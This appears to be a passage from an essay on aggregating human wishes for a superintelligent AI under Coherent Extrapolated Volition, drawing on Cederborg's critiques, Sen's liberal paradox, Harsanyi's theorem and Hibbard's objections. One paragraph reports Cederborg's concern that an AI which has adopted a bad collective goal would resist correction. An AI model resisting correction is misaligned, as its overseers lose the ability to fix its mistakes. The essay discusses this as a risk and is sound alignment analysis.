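In one variation, half of the heretics are willing to convert. The fanatics agree to spare this half if they vote to punish the other heretics, and they accept because it is the only way to remove the threat to themselves. In another variation, Steve wants everyone else punished but will accept extra resources instead. The more hateful he is, the more he gets, so a mildly spiteful person gets a small bonus and someone who only wishes others well gets none.

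Opposing hatreds don't cancel out in a bargain of this kind, because each is a separate threat that other people will make concessions to remove. Yudkowsky expected hatred to be weak in CEV because it tends to cancel out. He wrote that Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis pull in opposite directions, whereas the wishes of Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who loved everyone, add up. That may be true when an AI simply adds people's wishes together.

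### A say over wishes about oneself

Cederborg thought the lottery was only one instance of a more general fault. His wider argument takes the point of view of an ordinary person, also called Steve, who has no wish to hurt anyone and no special influence over the AI:

1. An AI that does what a group wants will adopt some of the group's wishes about Steve.
2. If the group has billions of members, Steve has practically no influence over which of those wishes it adopts.
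3. Some of the wishes may be to hurt him, and a superintelligence would be very good at finding what he cares about and damaging it.
4. The designers could have given every person a meaningful influence over wishes about themselves, without favouring Steve.

He concludes that Steve should oppose any AI of this kind, including every version of CEV. If the AI extrapolated everyone's wishes correctly, the result would be what the group wanted, so Steve would have no error to report.

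Under his proposed modification, the AI takes a wish about Steve into account only if it expresses concern for Steve's well-being or if Steve would approve of the AI counting it. The same rule applies to everyone. In the five-person example, the wish to spank the others meets neither condition, so the AI ignores it, the threat disappears and the other four get their cake.

The rule would protect Ruth less. Her family and the AI all wanted her to be calm for her own good, so their wishes would count even though she refused. The rule therefore protects people better from malicious wishes than from well-meant ones. The builders could fix this by requiring approval for well-meant wishes too, at least when they concern a permanent change to somebody's mind. But "Steve would approve" is still the AI's forecast, so the builders would also have to require his actual consent whenever he can give it.

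It is also hard to say which wishes are about Steve. A wish for him to suffer is clearly about him. A wish that nobody should eat meat is about him if he eats meat, and a wish for a flood barrier is about him if he owns the field where it would stand. If all of these count, everyone has a veto over nearly everything, which brings back the problem with requiring unanimity. If only wishes that name him count, the fanatics can get around the rule by wishing for heretics in general to be punished.

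#### The replies

Yudkowsky agreed with Cederborg about the lottery. In the note he added to Arbital's article, he considered a case in which 1 per cent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and this hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Without a deal, the lottery gives the other 99 per cent an expected value of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, so they would do slightly better to accept a future worth nothing to them. The 1 per cent can therefore claim everything. He called this more than enough reason not to use the lottery as the starting point for bargaining. He didn't endorse Cederborg's claim that every version of CEV has the same fault.

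Some commenters on Cederborg's post would exclude the fanatics. One accepted that excluding anyone makes it harder for people to agree on an AI, and might even lead to war, but thought fanatics were too unpopular for this to matter. The commenter also guessed that nobody would still favour eternal torture after reflection. Cederborg answered that the lottery gives the greatest advantage to whoever in the group is most determined to hurt others, whether or not the group includes religious fanatics. This is a good reply, because excluding the worst 1 per cent leaves the advantage with the next worst.

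Another commenter proposed two limits. People could have all knowledge of their existence deleted from other people's minds, and no one would have to live in an outcome without consenting to be there. Cederborg thought these limits would prevent some bad outcomes but not the one he had described. The fanatics want all heretics punished as a matter of principle, so they would still want this even if they couldn't remember any particular heretic.

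In a separate discussion, someone suggested to Cederborg that the will of humanity might itself give people more say within their own boundaries, as the law does with private homes. Cederborg doubted that an AI with such boundaries built in would still be doing what a group wants. Much of this disagreement is about what to call CEV. The important question, which also divided Rovner and Yudkowsky, is whether the first procedure guarantees the boundaries or a majority grants them and can later withdraw them.

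I find Cederborg's argument convincing against the lottery, but less so against collective procedures in general. The danger to Steve depends on what other people want for him and how the AI combines their wishes. If the AI adds wishes together and nearly everyone wishes Steve mildly well, a few people who hate him will have little effect. But Steve can't check either condition himself, and giving him a say over wishes that concern him would make him less dependent on both.

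Cederborg still holds the wider claim. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (January 2025), he argues that many proposed goals for an AI share the same underlying problem and that nobody should implement any goal that has it. These goals lack a feature he calls "Self Preference Adoption Decision Influence", which he regards as necessary for safety but far from sufficient. This is weaker than a full veto, requiring only that everyone have a meaningful influence over which wishes about them the AI adopts. He admits that it is often unclear whether a proposal has this feature. Its main use is to reject proposals that clearly lack it.

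One commenter on that post suggested first building an AI that follows instructions and leaving such questions until later. Cederborg accepted that this AI might help somewhat, but he didn't see how it would make the analysis any less urgent. His concern applies to the mistakes that are hardest to correct, because an AI that has successfully adopted a bad collective goal would resist correction for the same reason it would resist sabotage.

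### Two readers and one book

Even a small protected sphere can conflict with what everyone prefers, as the economist Amartya Sen proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970). In his example, there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, whom later writers usually call Prude and Lewd. The possible outcomes are that Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, or neither does.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
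|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude would rather read the book himself than let it corrupt Lewd. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would get even more enjoyment from the thought of Prude having to read it.

Suppose an AI gives each of them the last word on their own reading, and also follows any preference that they share.

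- Whether Prude or nobody reads the book is Prude's business, and he prefers nobody.
- Whether Lewd or nobody reads it is Lewd's business, and he prefers to read it.
- Both of them prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it.

So the AI must rank Lewd reading above nobody reading, nobody reading above Prude reading, and Prude reading above Lewd reading. This ranking is circular, so whichever outcome the AI picks, its rules rank another one higher. Sen proved that no method of ranking outcomes can handle every possible set of preferences, respect unanimous preferences, let at least two people each decide the ranking of one pair of outcomes, and always avoid circular rankings.

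The result bears directly on CEV, which acts on wishes that agree. Prude and Lewd agree only that it would be better for Prude to read the book than for Lewd to read it. But if each decides for himself, Lewd reads it and Prude doesn't.

Philosophers and economists have proposed several ways to resolve the contradiction. One is to ignore *meddlesome preferences*, which are preferences about how other people run their own lives. Cederborg's rule would similarly discount Prude's wish about Lewd's reading, unless the wish expressed concern for Lewd or Lewd approved of it. If the AI ignores both men's meddlesome preferences, Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't. This removes the contradiction, but both men would have preferred that Prude read the book and Lewd didn't.

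Another proposed solution is to let people trade their rights, as Allan Gibbard suggested in 1974. Prude could agree to read the book if Lewd agreed not to, and both would prefer the result. Sen doubted that this settles the matter, because somebody would have to check that Prude was reading the book and that Lewd wasn't. An AI could check this easily, but many people would dislike being supervised more than they dislike the book.

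Robert Nozick treated rights as limits on what society may choose, rather than as part of its ranking of outcomes. On this view, Prude and Lewd each decide what to read, and the AI ranks only the outcomes that remain. This avoids the circle by giving up the guarantee that the AI will follow a unanimous preference.

People might also stop caring about what others read if they knew more and had thought longer. Extrapolation would then remove the conflict. But an AI that relied on this would need to be right about both men. If Prude still objects after a century of simulated reflection, the AI has to choose between the rules.

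An AI that can measure the strength of people's wishes still faces Sen's result, because the three rankings contradict each other however strongly anyone feels. It does escape Kenneth Arrow's more famous result, that no method of combining people's rankings can meet a few mild conditions unless one person dictates the outcome. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013), a discussion on LessWrong, the most highly rated reply suggested that John Harsanyi's theorem, which allows for strength of preference, was more relevant to CEV than Arrow's. Harsanyi showed that if everyone's preferences about risky choices are consistent, the group's are too, and the group respects unanimity, then the group's preferences are a weighted sum of the individuals'.

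Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights, and nobody has a veto under a weighted sum. With equal weights, a plan that is worth +1 to each of 1,000 people and −500 to Ruth totals +500, so it goes ahead. Raising her weight above 2 would stop this plan, but it would have to be above 20 to stop one that gave +1 to each of 10,000 people at the same loss to her. A designer who wants Ruth's refusal to be final has to add it as a separate rule and accept that the AI will sometimes pass up an outcome that everyone would prefer.

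When a decision would permanently alter somebody's mind, it seems reasonable to accept this drawback of respecting individual rights. Sen's conflict arises only when two people care more about each other's choices than about their own. If the AI respects their rights and they dislike the result, they can still talk to each other and swap the book. But if the AI overrides Ruth's refusal because enough other people would benefit, nobody can give her back the choice.

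### Deciding once or continuing to ask

All of these methods assume that the AI will find some collective wishes to work with. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005; SIAI was the Singularity Institute), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, doubted that it would. He pointed out that a prediction of the future is a range of possible futures with different probabilities, and that humankind may want different things in different futures, however powerful the computer that makes the predictions.

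Yudkowsky had planned for this by having the AI leave open what it couldn't predict, and shut down if it found nothing coherent. Hibbard replied that shutting down one AI wouldn't stop other people from building theirs by different methods. A procedure that fails safely protects people from its own mistakes, but doesn't reduce the dangers that already existed.

Some people propose extrapolating the wishes of a smaller group to get more agreement. One LessWrong writer suggested Nobel Prize winners, partly because they would disagree less than humanity as a whole. Commenters objected that Nobel Prize winners are highly unusual, and that a small, similar group with large egos could go badly wrong together. Agreement within such a group is also poor evidence that the AI has understood what everyone else wants. Yudkowsky had already rejected any selection by the programmers, because he thought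 people should follow the advice they would give to a project run by their enemies. Neither he nor programmers from al-Qaeda would want the other side to extrapolate only the wise men it chose.

Hibbard also objected to the idea of a final answer. He read CEV as a plan to compute humanity's collective volition in advance and give the result to a superintelligence as its values. He thought all of history suggests that progress has no end point. He wanted the AI to recognise human happiness and unhappiness, combine them into a single value for all humans, weight the long term heavily, and keep interacting with people as it learned.

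His reading is a little unfair, since Yudkowsky meant CEV to be a first procedure that would replace itself. But Yudkowsky did expect the programmers' special role to end at some point. After that, the AI would work mainly from its own forecasts of what people want, whereas Hibbard's would keep receiving evidence from the people themselves.

Some collective mistakes are easier to correct if the AI continues to interact with people. If the flood barrier causes more misery than the AI predicted, an AI that keeps listening will find out, and the town may still be able to take the barrier down. Continued interaction wouldn't have helped Ruth, because calm Ruth is happy and Hibbard's AI would record her treatment as a success. Combining everyone's happiness also doesn't give anyone a veto. If the barrier makes 990 people slightly happier and ruins ten, the AI may leave it in place even after hearing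 and understanding all ten complaints.
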